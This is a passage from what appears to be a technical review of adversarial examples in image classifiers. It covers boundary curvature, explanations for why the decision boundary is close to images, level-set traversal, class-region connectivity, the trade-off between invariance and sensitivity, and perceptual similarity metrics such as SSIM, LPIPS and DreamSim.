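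These results relate the boundary's volume to accuracy on ordinary images, not to robustness. A flat boundary close to every image has little volume but leaves every image vulnerable, while a crumpled one can have a large volume without making images vulnerable if it lies far from them. The regions sampled around training images were also wide. In most experiments, each pixel value could differ from the original by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most sampled images were visibly noisy.

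### Linearity at adversarial distances

A ReLU network is exactly linear within one linear region but highly nonlinear over the distance between unrelated photographs. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) studied how much the gradient changes over a distance between these two scales, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

They divided perturbations into 100 steps and compared the gradient at each step with the starting gradient, for an ImageNet classifier and a CIFAR-100 classifier. In random directions, the gradient hardly changed. In adversarial directions, small changes in the gradient added up to a larger one. The average size of this total change was nearly the same for both classifiers, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. In the examples they plotted, class scores predicted linearly from the starting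 gradient stayed close to the actual scores.

The MALT attack uses this near-linearity to choose its targets. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, while MALT considers 100 classes and targets the nine closest by the linear distance formula. On the best ImageNet model tested, MALT lowered the estimated robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 59.90 per cent to 59.84 per cent and took about a fifth of the time. In two examples, the attack succeeded with target classes that had only the 18th and 52nd highest scores. The gradient at the original image was therefore a good guide to which boundary was nearest.

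All the models in these experiments had defences against attack, mostly from adversarial training, which itself makes models more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the gradient changed over a short but finite distance, because a ReLU network has no curvature within a linear region. After 20 further rounds of training on adversarial images, the curvature of the loss had fallen sharply and the boundary was visibly flatter. The effect on attacks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 was as follows:

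| Share of images still classified correctly | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

On the original network, one step was a poor substitute for 20 because the gradient changed too much along the way. After the extra training, one step worked nearly as well as 20. We therefore can't assume that ordinary models are locally linear just because robust ones are.

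To test whether lower curvature causes the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. Under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 36.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 43.7 per cent for an adversarially trained network and zero for an ordinary one. Reducing curvature gave most of the benefit of adversarial training, at least against this attack. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a provable upper bound on a whole network's curvature from bounds for its layers, and proposes penalising this bound during training.

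### Why the boundary is so close

These measurements don't explain why the boundary lies so near ordinary images. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a hidden layer stores more features than it has neurons. Four other proposed causes concern the input space rather than the network's representations.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are easy to fool because they are nearly linear over short distances, so tiny changes to many pixel values add up as they do in a linear classifier. The success of one-step attacks supports this, as does the near-linearity that Melamed and colleagues measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues object that more linear networks are harder to fool. The two positions are compatible because slope and curvature have separate effects. In the quadratic formula, a linear loss gives a distance of c/g, which is short when the slope g is steep, and curvature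 shortens it further. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training produces slopes so steep relative to the margins. It also explains small l-infinity distances better than small l2 distances, which need not shrink as pixels are added.

Features in the data may explain the steep slopes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and a small perturbation can reverse a faint one. As evidence, they perturbed training images until a network assigned them to other classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained a new network on them. The new labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. Modas (2022),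 in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, also links the distance to the boundary with the features in the data, and finds that networks tend to ignore features that don't help separate the classes.

Several proofs cited by Melamed and colleagues show that networks with random weights, which have learned no features, also have adversarial examples. This is the main difficulty for the view that predictive features cause adversarial examples, because it means such features can't be a necessary cause. They may still be a cause in trained networks, and they would explain why two networks trained on different images sometimes make the same error.

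A third group of researchers points to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Most of the volume of a ball in 10,000 dimensions lies very close to any flat cut through its centre, an example of what mathematicians call concentration of measure. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, used data from two concentric spheres to show that even an accurate classifier can leave typical points close to an error. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues use two overlapping balls of radius 1, one for each class, and a classifier that cuts halfway between their centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart and the points are spread evenly in 10,000 dimensions, their theorems imply that:

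- the classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million;
- all but about two points in a million have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1;
- a random perturbation of up to 0.1 leads to a wrong label at most about three times in 100,000.

Real networks show the same contrast between adversarial and random changes, but less sharply. On two-class problems from CIFAR-10, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image whose label an attack had changed. When the perturbations were up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, at least one changed the label for only 0.17 per cent of test images. At up to ten times the size, the figure was 41 per cent. If the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance, their theorem would limit that second figure to about one image in 5,000. Part of the gap may arise because attacks overestimate the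 shortest distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 40 per cent shorter, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues found in some of their exact calculations, a flat boundary would also give roughly 40 per cent.

High dimension can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training moves the boundary further away without changing the number of pixels. The two-ball model also assumes that the classes almost touch. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues respond to the objection that the model is too simple by generalizing it to any data distribution and a curved boundary. But the general version's guarantee of nearby adversarial examples is only strong if most of the data already lie close to the boundary. The theory therefore explains why random noise rarely produces adversarial examples even when they exist, but not why a trained network's boundary is so close to the data.

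The fourth explanation does address where training puts the boundary. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they lie near a low-dimensional surface in input space, called the data manifold. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that training places the boundary along this surface, with shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. A short step off the surface then changes the label.

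In a simple case, all the training images lie in a flat subspace. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is then a combination of training images, so it can't change the part of the vector that points out of the subspace. That part keeps its random starting value, so the network responds to changes that never occur in the data. According to Melamed and colleagues, earlier work had proved that two-layer networks have adversarial perturbations in these directions. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the network, the gradient in these directions also changes little over adversarial distances. In this setting, the linear and manifold explanations are both correct, because the leftover random weights make the network sensitive to these directions, and the network is close enough to linear along them that a small step can change the label.

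If the manifold explanation is right, removing a network's sensitivity to changes off the surface should make it much more robust. Bell and colleagues tested this by reducing MNIST digits to a flat subspace with 28 components and penalising any part of the gradient that pointed out of it. Accuracy under a one-step attack improved, but the gain under PGD was too small for them to call the network robust, and adversarial training did considerably better. They suggest that a flat model of the surface can't protect against a nonlinear attack. This doesn't convincingly support the manifold explanation, because their reduced digits do lie on a flat surface.

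In the manifold explanation, adversarial directions are left over from random starting weights, while in the feature explanation they carry real information about the class. The curvature measurements don't settle this. Adversarial perturbations lie largely in directions in which photographs differ little, as the manifold explanation predicts, but small differences can still help predict the class. Transfer between networks is a better test, because random leftovers should differ from one network to the next, whereas networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same features. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations and tried them on an MNIST network trained on different digit images, the perturbations caused far more errors than random noise did, so leftover weights can't account for everything. But the perturbations transferred weakly at their original size,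 so some sensitivities may be peculiar to each network.

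## Paths that keep the label while the picture changes

The decision boundary is close to a photograph in a few directions and much further away in most others. A path that avoids those few directions can turn the photograph into a picture of something else without changing the model's label. Researchers call this fault under-sensitivity or excessive invariance, because the model does not respond to changes that a person would notice at once.

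### Steps at right angles to the gradient

A short step at a right angle to the gradient leaves the model's confidence almost unchanged. The small change in confidence shrinks with the square of the step's length.

In the toy model with margin x² + 4y² − 1, the gradient at (2, 1) is (4, 8), and the direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to it. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the margin by 0.016, while a step of the same length against the gradient lowers it by 0.86. With a step of 0.01, the rise is 0.00016 and the fall is 0.089. A path of many short sideways steps therefore changes the margin very little, provided the search recomputes the gradient after each step.

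High-dimensional inputs allow many such paths. A ReLU network has a constant gradient within each linear region, so the gradient takes at most n values along a straight line through n regions. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that, with 150,528 input dimensions, about 150,528 − n independent directions are typically at right angles to all of these gradients.

### Level-set traversal

Their level-set traversal algorithm, which produced the terrier labelled "goose", starts from a source picture and moves towards a target picture of another class. It repeats these steps up to 400 times:

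1. Subtract the current picture from the target. The difference, D, points straight at the target.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for the source class.
3. Subtract from D its component along g, which is (g·D / ‖g‖²) g. The remainder is at a right angle to the gradient.
4. Move the picture by 1 per cent of the remainder.
5. Add a small correction against the gradient, of at most 0.002 per colour value, to restore any confidence lost through curvature.
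6. If confidence in the source class is more than 0.2 below its starting value, stop and return the previous picture.

Keeping the label hardly slows the search. If step 3 removed nothing, each round would leave 99 per cent of the distance to the target, and 100 rounds would leave 37 per cent. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, the root-mean-square difference from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so each further 100 rounds also left about 37 per cent.

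The correction in step 5 is tiny but necessary. Without it, the average difference at the end was 0.093 instead of 0.008. With a correction a tenth of the usual size, it was 0.007.

### How far one label extends

For the main experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 ImageNet source photographs with five random targets from other classes. They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer that divides a picture into patches and combines information across them. They used a standard version of each model and one adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

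They compared the final pictures with the targets using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance. They also measured confidence in the source class along the straight line from each source to each of its final pictures, and across triangles whose corners were a source and two of its final pictures.

| Model | SSIM | LPIPS | Confidence at source | Along lines | In triangles |
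|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.915 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.973 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.898 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from their targets by about two grey levels per value. The algorithm's route can bend, but confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source, then fell rapidly slightly beyond the end of that line. The high-confidence region therefore looks like a star, with the source at the centre and an arm reaching towards each target. Much of the space between the arms appears to lie outside the region, given the lower triangle figure.

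The final picture in such a search is also an ordinary adversarial example, because it is almost identical to a photograph of a terrier but the model labels it "goose". If the model labels the terrier photograph correctly, a very short adversarial path leads from that photograph to the final picture, where the long label-preserving path from the goose ends.

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's triangle confidence from 0.56 to 0.83, even though it lowered confidence at the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that it makes under-sensitivity worse. Distance from the targets explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The robust model's final pictures were further from their targets (0.029 on average, compared with 0.008), and high confidence is easier to maintain across a triangle that stops short of its targets. When the standard network's searches stopped at a difference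 of 0.019, its triangle confidence was 0.61, and at 0.052 it was 0.70.

In the transformer DeiT-S, by contrast, adversarial training lowered triangle confidence from 0.68 to 0.59, roughly in line with the model's lower confidence at the source. Its final pictures also kept visible traces of the source. The claim that adversarial training enlarges these regions is therefore better supported for ResNet-50 than for image models in general.

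### Whether a class region is in one piece

A region with long arms could still be one of many separate regions with the same label. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by looking for paths that keep the same label between pairs of inputs that share it. Their algorithm first checks the straight line between the two inputs. If the label changes along the line, the algorithm takes the midpoint, applies the smallest perturbation that restores the label if the midpoint has a different one, and repeats the process on each half.

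They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and random noise that they had perturbed to get the same label. The results suggested that a path always exists. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average but were only about 0.01 per cent longer than the straight line. A single bend at the midpoint would add that much length if it were displaced from the line by 0.7 per cent of the distance between the pictures.

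The check used samples spaced at about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two pictures, so it could have missed narrow gaps. The regions are not convex. In tests on three other networks, a random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, and mixtures of more photographs did so less often.

In their work on input-space mode connectivity, Vrabel and colleagues required the loss to stay below 0.001 along the path, which means a confidence of at least 99.9 per cent. This is stricter than requiring only the right label. A "mode" is an input with very low loss for a class, and two modes are connected if the loss stays low along a path between them. In their main example, the bend that joined two photographs changed no pixel by more than about 5 per cent of the picture's maximum value. They suggest that paths to adversarial examples need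 more bends because these examples lie nearer the edge of the class's region.

They also conjecture that connectivity comes from high-dimensional geometry and doesn't require training. As evidence, they used a path of four straight segments to join two synthetic inputs in a ResNet-18 with random weights. Their theoretical argument divides the input space into tiny cubes and groups them by the network's output. In 150,528 dimensions, each cube shares a face with 301,056 others. If only one cube in a thousand had a given output, and the outputs were independent, each cube would still have about 300 neighbours with that output. Chains of matching cubes would then link most of the space, according to percolation theory, which studies when random local links form long-range connections.

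The outputs of neighbouring cubes are not independent, so this argument is a sketch rather than a proof. Vrabel and colleagues expect the correlation to help, because nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

But high dimension doesn't guarantee simple regions. Swaminathan and Akgün tried to fill loops with surfaces of a single label on CIFAR-100. They succeeded for all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights, which suggests that training makes the regions simpler. The remaining loops were unresolved, which doesn't prove that the regions have holes. They also had to adjust the random networks' scores, because one of those networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label.

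They checked their method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill loops around holes with a radius of at least half a grey level per pixel, but wrongly filled loops around holes half that size or smaller. Their evidence that regions have no holes therefore can't rule out holes that small.

### Why straight lines can fail

One result seems to contradict these findings. Balasubramanian and colleagues used standard targeted attacks to give photographs the labels of other photographs, then drew a straight line from each adversarial example to a real photograph of its new class. Across 1,000 pairs, the standard ResNet-50's median confidence in that class was high at both ends of the line but fell almost to zero in between.

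The results are compatible because a straight line can leave a region that a bent path stays inside. Two points on opposite sides of a ring are connected around the ring, although the straight line between them crosses the hole. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, similarly note that two inputs can be disconnected within a slice of the input space even if a path joins them in the full space. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* illustrates a case where the straight line to a targeted adversarial example crosses other regions but a bent path does not.

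The detour can be short even where confidence in the label is near zero, because the class boundary is close. A small perturbation can remove a picture's label, and an equally small one can often restore it.

Level-set traversal also produces adversarial examples, but the model's confidence stays high along the straight line from the source picture to each of them. The traversal starts at the real source picture and maintains confidence in that picture's class throughout, while a standard targeted attack checks only the label at its endpoint. So whether confidence stays high along the straight line depends on which of the many possible adversarial examples the algorithm finds.

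Lines between images still contain useful information about a network even if its regions are connected. Li and colleagues counted the separate stretches of constant label along lines between CIFAR-10 training images. Networks with fewer stretches had smaller gaps between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 between the count and the gap in each of three network designs.

### Confident labels for noise

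The traversal covers the space between photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a confidence above 90 per cent. They then used the participation ratio to estimate how many dimensions the resulting inputs occupied. This ratio is k if the inputs vary equally in k directions and not at all in others.

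For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the estimated dimension of a class region was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this also explains adversarial examples, because a class region that extends in almost every direction must pass close to every picture. They had predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have lower-dimensional class regions, and they found this pattern across 18 networks.

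The size of the estimate depends partly on the method. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so a search that changes it only slightly will return inputs that still vary this way. The result shows that inputs classified with high confidence exist close to noise throughout the space, but not that one class fills the space. The link with robustness may also have a simpler cause. Robust CIFAR-10 networks usually have confidences of only 60 to 70 per cent on real images, so reaching 90 per cent may require larger changes, which would leave less of the original noise.

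A toy calculation in the same paper shows a further gap in the explanation. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. When the ellipsoid's dimension is raised to the maximum, the average squared distance between a random point and the region falls from about 500 to about 50. This corresponds to an l2 distance of about 7, but a perturbation of 8/255 per value has an l2 size of at most 1.7.

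### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Defences against adversarial examples train a model to keep its label constant when an input changes within a norm budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that this can make the model ignore changes that people see.

Suppose the smallest change that alters what a person sees in a picture has size r, but some larger changes don't alter it. A model that keeps its label constant only for changes up to size r may mislabel the picture after one of the larger, harmless changes, but a model that keeps its label constant beyond r will give the old label to a picture that now shows something else. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of l2 size 19, and they describe random noise of the same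 size as imperceptible, so no single l2 budget can treat both changes correctly.

A distance measure would avoid the problem if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. But anyone with such a measure could classify a new picture by finding its nearest labelled example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, as Tramèr and colleagues prove.

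Their main experiment used MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to design a perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 0.4. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 37 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88 per cent of these changed class by the same standard.

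They then tested a model certified for exactly this budget. It provably gives 87 per cent of digits the correct test label under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its labels matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only about 60 per cent of the time (the paper gives both 60 and 63). On the handmade ones, its labels matched people's 12 per cent of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is correct, but counting its result as robustness assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes what the digit is.

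Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also matched people's labels on these altered digits less often than an undefended network did, so the problem is not limited to large budgets such as 0.4, which can turn a black pixel mid-grey. The undefended network was also unreliable. On digits that people had relabelled after changes within a budget of 0.3, it matched the new labels 33 per cent of the time, compared with zero for a network adversarially trained at that budget. The fault therefore existed before adversarial training made it worse, which fits the long label-preserving paths in standard ImageNet models.

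Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because the test set contains few such pictures. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8. Small changes to each pixel hardly affect that count, even though it doesn't define an 8. Including small rotations and shifts in training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

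Later work suggests that other training methods can ease the trade-off. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both kinds of example at the same time rather than one after the other. It also found that the algorithm in earlier work mislabeled some examples, so it used human labels instead. The agreement figures above already used human labels, so this problem doesn't affect them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) report preliminary improvements on both kinds of error from a method that doesn't rely only on norm budgets.

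Adversarial training can leave mismatches with human vision deep inside a network as well. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) changed images so that their representation in one layer moved as far as possible while the activation of a later unit stayed the same. For networks trained against l2 perturbations, people found the images much harder to classify when the change targeted deep layers, while standard networks showed the opposite trend.

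The trade-off also appears on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some attacked images that had fooled their most robust network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10 per cent of all attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, which would limit human accuracy to about 90 per cent. A model with perfect robust accuracy at this budget would have to give those images labels that people reject. The share of such images is probably lower for attacks on standard networks, where the perturbations usually look like noise.

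## Limits on visible change

An adversarial example doesn't have to be imperceptible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. It only has to cause a mistake. An adversarial path does need a limit on visible change, and Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two tests for such a limit:

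- It is necessary for similarity if every picture that looks like the original falls within it. If some fall outside, attacks that respect the limit will miss them, and a model trained against those attacks may not resist them.
- It is sufficient for similarity if every picture within it looks like the original. If some don't, an attack may return an obviously changed picture, and adversarial training may teach the model to mislabel it.

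"Looks like the original" can mean that people can't tell the altered picture from the original, or only that they would give both the same label. A photograph with light but visible noise meets the second standard but not the first.

### Norms on three hard cases

Two pictures can look similar even when the difference between them has a large norm. If a 224 by 224 picture is black on the left and white on the right, sliding it sideways by one pixel flips a single column between black and white. People would hardly notice, but the change has an l-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an l2 size of √672, or about 26. Moving every colour value by 3/255 has an l2 size of 4.6. If the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same slide flips every value and gives an l2 size of 388, the largest possible. For two slightly shifted and rotated photographs of 32 by 32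 pixels, Sharif and colleagues report that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed.

A small norm isn't sufficient for similarity either, because a small edit in the right place can change what people see in an image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. Sharif and colleagues tested such cases by showing separate groups of people unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered to mislead both people and the network. They used MNIST for the l0 norm and CIFAR-10 for the other two norms. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

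| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, nearly 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the first row, one of the researchers edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The attack changed slightly more pixels and misled almost nobody. The l-infinity size of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might exclude the misleading pictures. But smaller budgets would also exclude some ordinary adversarial examples.

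The third hard case is a change that stays the same size but moves to another part of the picture. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to increase a perturbation with the arrow keys until they could just see a difference. Among the 42 participants who passed the attention checks, the median threshold was 62 grey levels per value when the perturbation changed 288 red values scattered over a picture of a cat, and 37 when it changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same size in every lp norm, so this result counts against all of them as measures of visible change.

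The visibility of a change depends on texture as well as position. People see noise more easily on a clear sky than on grass, an effect called visual masking, but the noise has the same norm in both places.

### Structural similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity index, takes texture into account. For two greyscale patches x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σₓᵧ, its usual form is

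SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominators away from zero, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Software usually calculates the score for many small patches and averages the results.

Suppose an attack adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 to a patch. If the patch was uniform grey, the second factor is 0.0009/0.0018, so SSIM falls to 0.5. If the patch had a strong texture with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the noise, SSIM falls only to 0.99, even though the noise has the same norm.

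Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use SSIM in two ways when searching for adversarial examples. The first method minimises a loss that reaches zero once the label has changed, while requiring SSIM to be at least ζ. The second minimises the same loss plus λ(ζ − SSIM), where λ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. SSIM is hard to optimise because it is a product of two factors, so they limited each factor separately. Their algorithm alternates between changing the image to lower the total of the loss and penalties, and increasing the penalty weight for any limit the image violates.

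On an MNIST image of a 3, the SSIM (structural similarity) attack and an existing norm-based attack produced perturbations of almost equal size in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The norm-based result had an SSIM of 0.39 and was nearly unrecognisable, while the SSIM attack's result had an SSIM of 0.58 and was still easy for a person to read. The SSIM attack also changed almost every label on a network that PGD had fooled only 7 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven, since PGD had to stay within an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and the SSIM attack did not, but it shows that the network's resistance didn't extend to other changes that leave a digit readable.

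SSIM fails both of Sharif's tests, because a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to be similar. A slightly moved picture of a horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original. Swapping one person's face for another's in a photograph gave an SSIM of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 from adding noise to the same photograph.

### Distances between representations

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two pictures by their activations in an image classifier. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it as follows:

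1. Pass each picture through the network and record the activations of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Divide the activations of each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector, φ(x), and take the l2 distance:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also gives each channel a weight, fitted to experiments in which people chose which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights.

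Their first attack, a perceptual version of PGD, maximises the negative of the margin subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Near the current picture, a small step δ changes φ by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of φ's derivatives. If ∇f is the gradient of the attack's objective, the best step of a given perceptual size points along

(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇f

With the ordinary l2 norm, J would be the identity matrix and this would be a plain gradient step. With LPIPS, the step is larger in directions that hardly affect the activations. For example, suppose the input has two values, the gradient is (1, 1), and the activations respond ten times as strongly to the second value as to the first. The step then changes the first value 100 times as much as the second. If the picture is then outside the limit, the attack moves it back to the edge.

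Their second attack turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises

negative margin − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so a change costs nothing until it exceeds ε. The attack adjusts λ to find an adversarial example within the limit.

### Colour, moved brightness and deformation

Colour-difference formulas convert each pixel from red, green and blue to a lightness L and two colour coordinates, a and b. The designers of these coordinates chose them so that equal distances would look about equally different. The simplest formula is

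ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

An attack can minimise the total difference over all pixels plus a penalty for keeping the old label. Hameed and György mention an attack by Zhao and colleagues that uses a colour distance of this kind. This sum treats each pixel separately, so it ignores texture and position. Other attacks keep the shapes in a picture and shift its hue and saturation, or restrict each object to a natural range of colours. According to *Demiguise Attack* (2021), both methods produce unrealistic pictures that people easily notice.

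The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one picture into another by moving brightness between pixels. Moving an amount m over a distance r takes m × r units of work. If a black picture has one white pixel, moving that pixel either 1 place or 100 places changes the picture by √2 in the l2 norm, but the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 100. An attack can take a gradient step and then find the nearest picture within the permitted distance, or choose each step by solving a simpler problem inside the permitted set. In tests by the German organisation appliedAI, two such attacks took about 5 and 15 minutes for each batch of 64 pictures.

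Limits on spatial deformation measure a change by how far each pixel moves. The new value at position (i, j) is the old value at (i + u, j + v), and the attack searches for the displacements u and v instead of new colours. Positions between pixels take a weighted average of their neighbours, which gives the attack a usable gradient. The limit can cap the largest displacement, which is 1 for a one-pixel shift, or penalise differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The penalty prevents tearing, but it is zero for a uniform shift, however far the picture moves.

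None of these limits covers all the changes the others allow. A deformation can't add faint noise, and a colour formula assigns a very large distance to a one-pixel shift of a striped picture. Allowing any change that satisfies at least one of several limits covers more cases but, as Sharif and colleagues observe, it also admits the visibly changed pictures that each limit fails to exclude. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) avoids formulas by asking people to judge similarity during the search. This needs only a few rounds per example, but adversarial training would require repeated judgements on every training picture.

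### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that one good perceptual metric could replace the list. Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation within an LPIPS limit instead of a norm budget. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with five attacks not used in the perceptual training. The attacks changed pictures within l2 and l-infinity budgets, deformed them, recoloured them or altered their JPEG compression. The third column of the table counts a picture only if the network resisted all five attacks.

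| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under all five attacks | Accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual adversarial | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The gain in the third column is large for a network that was not trained on these attacks. But the last column shows that a strong enough search could almost always fool the network with the kind of change it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the perceptually trained network with the best result across all attacks also did worse under an l-infinity attack of 8/255 than a network trained on l-infinity attacks, scoring 28.7 per cent compared with 49.0 per cent.

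To check the metric, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS when AlexNet supplied the activations. This correlation was calculated from averages for whole attacks at given strengths, not from individual pictures, so a metric could score well and still be badly wrong about a particular photograph. That matters here because a limit on a single path depends on the metric being accurate for that path's pictures.

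### How well newer metrics work

Most of the recent evidence concerns DreamSim, which combines several networks and adjusts them to fit people's judgements of similarity. It does better than SSIM and LPIPS on several tests:

- *MS-GS* (2025) shifted pictures by a few pixels. SSIM fell steeply, while the DreamSim score stayed almost flat.
- *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) blurred pictures by increasing amounts. SSIM and LPIPS changed sharply at the first slight blur and very little afterwards, while DreamSim followed the severity. It changed gradually for 10 of the 12 kinds of damage tested.
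- *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared pairs of crops from original textures with pairs that mixed an original and a generated crop. Over 10,000 pairs of each kind, DreamSim rated the two originals as closer more consistently than LPIPS and another metric did.

These tests measure whether a metric ranks visible differences in a sensible order. A limit on an adversarial path needs a threshold below which people see no change, and a metric can rank well without providing one. *CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that even recent metrics don't fully match human judgements that depend on the task or the viewer, and cites a comparison in which correlations with human perception were far from perfect.

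Papers on attacks still report the older metrics, which can disagree. *DASH* (2025) lists scores for four CIFAR-10 attacks that don't need the network's gradients. The attack with the smallest LPIPS distance, 0.0025, also has the lowest SSIM, so it is the least visible of the four by LPIPS and the most visible by SSIM.

A metric built from a neural network can also have adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with a reference picture and two distorted copies, where people and the metrics agree on which copy is closer to the reference. Imperceptible perturbations often reversed the metrics' ranking. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a version of LPIPS designed to resist such perturbations.

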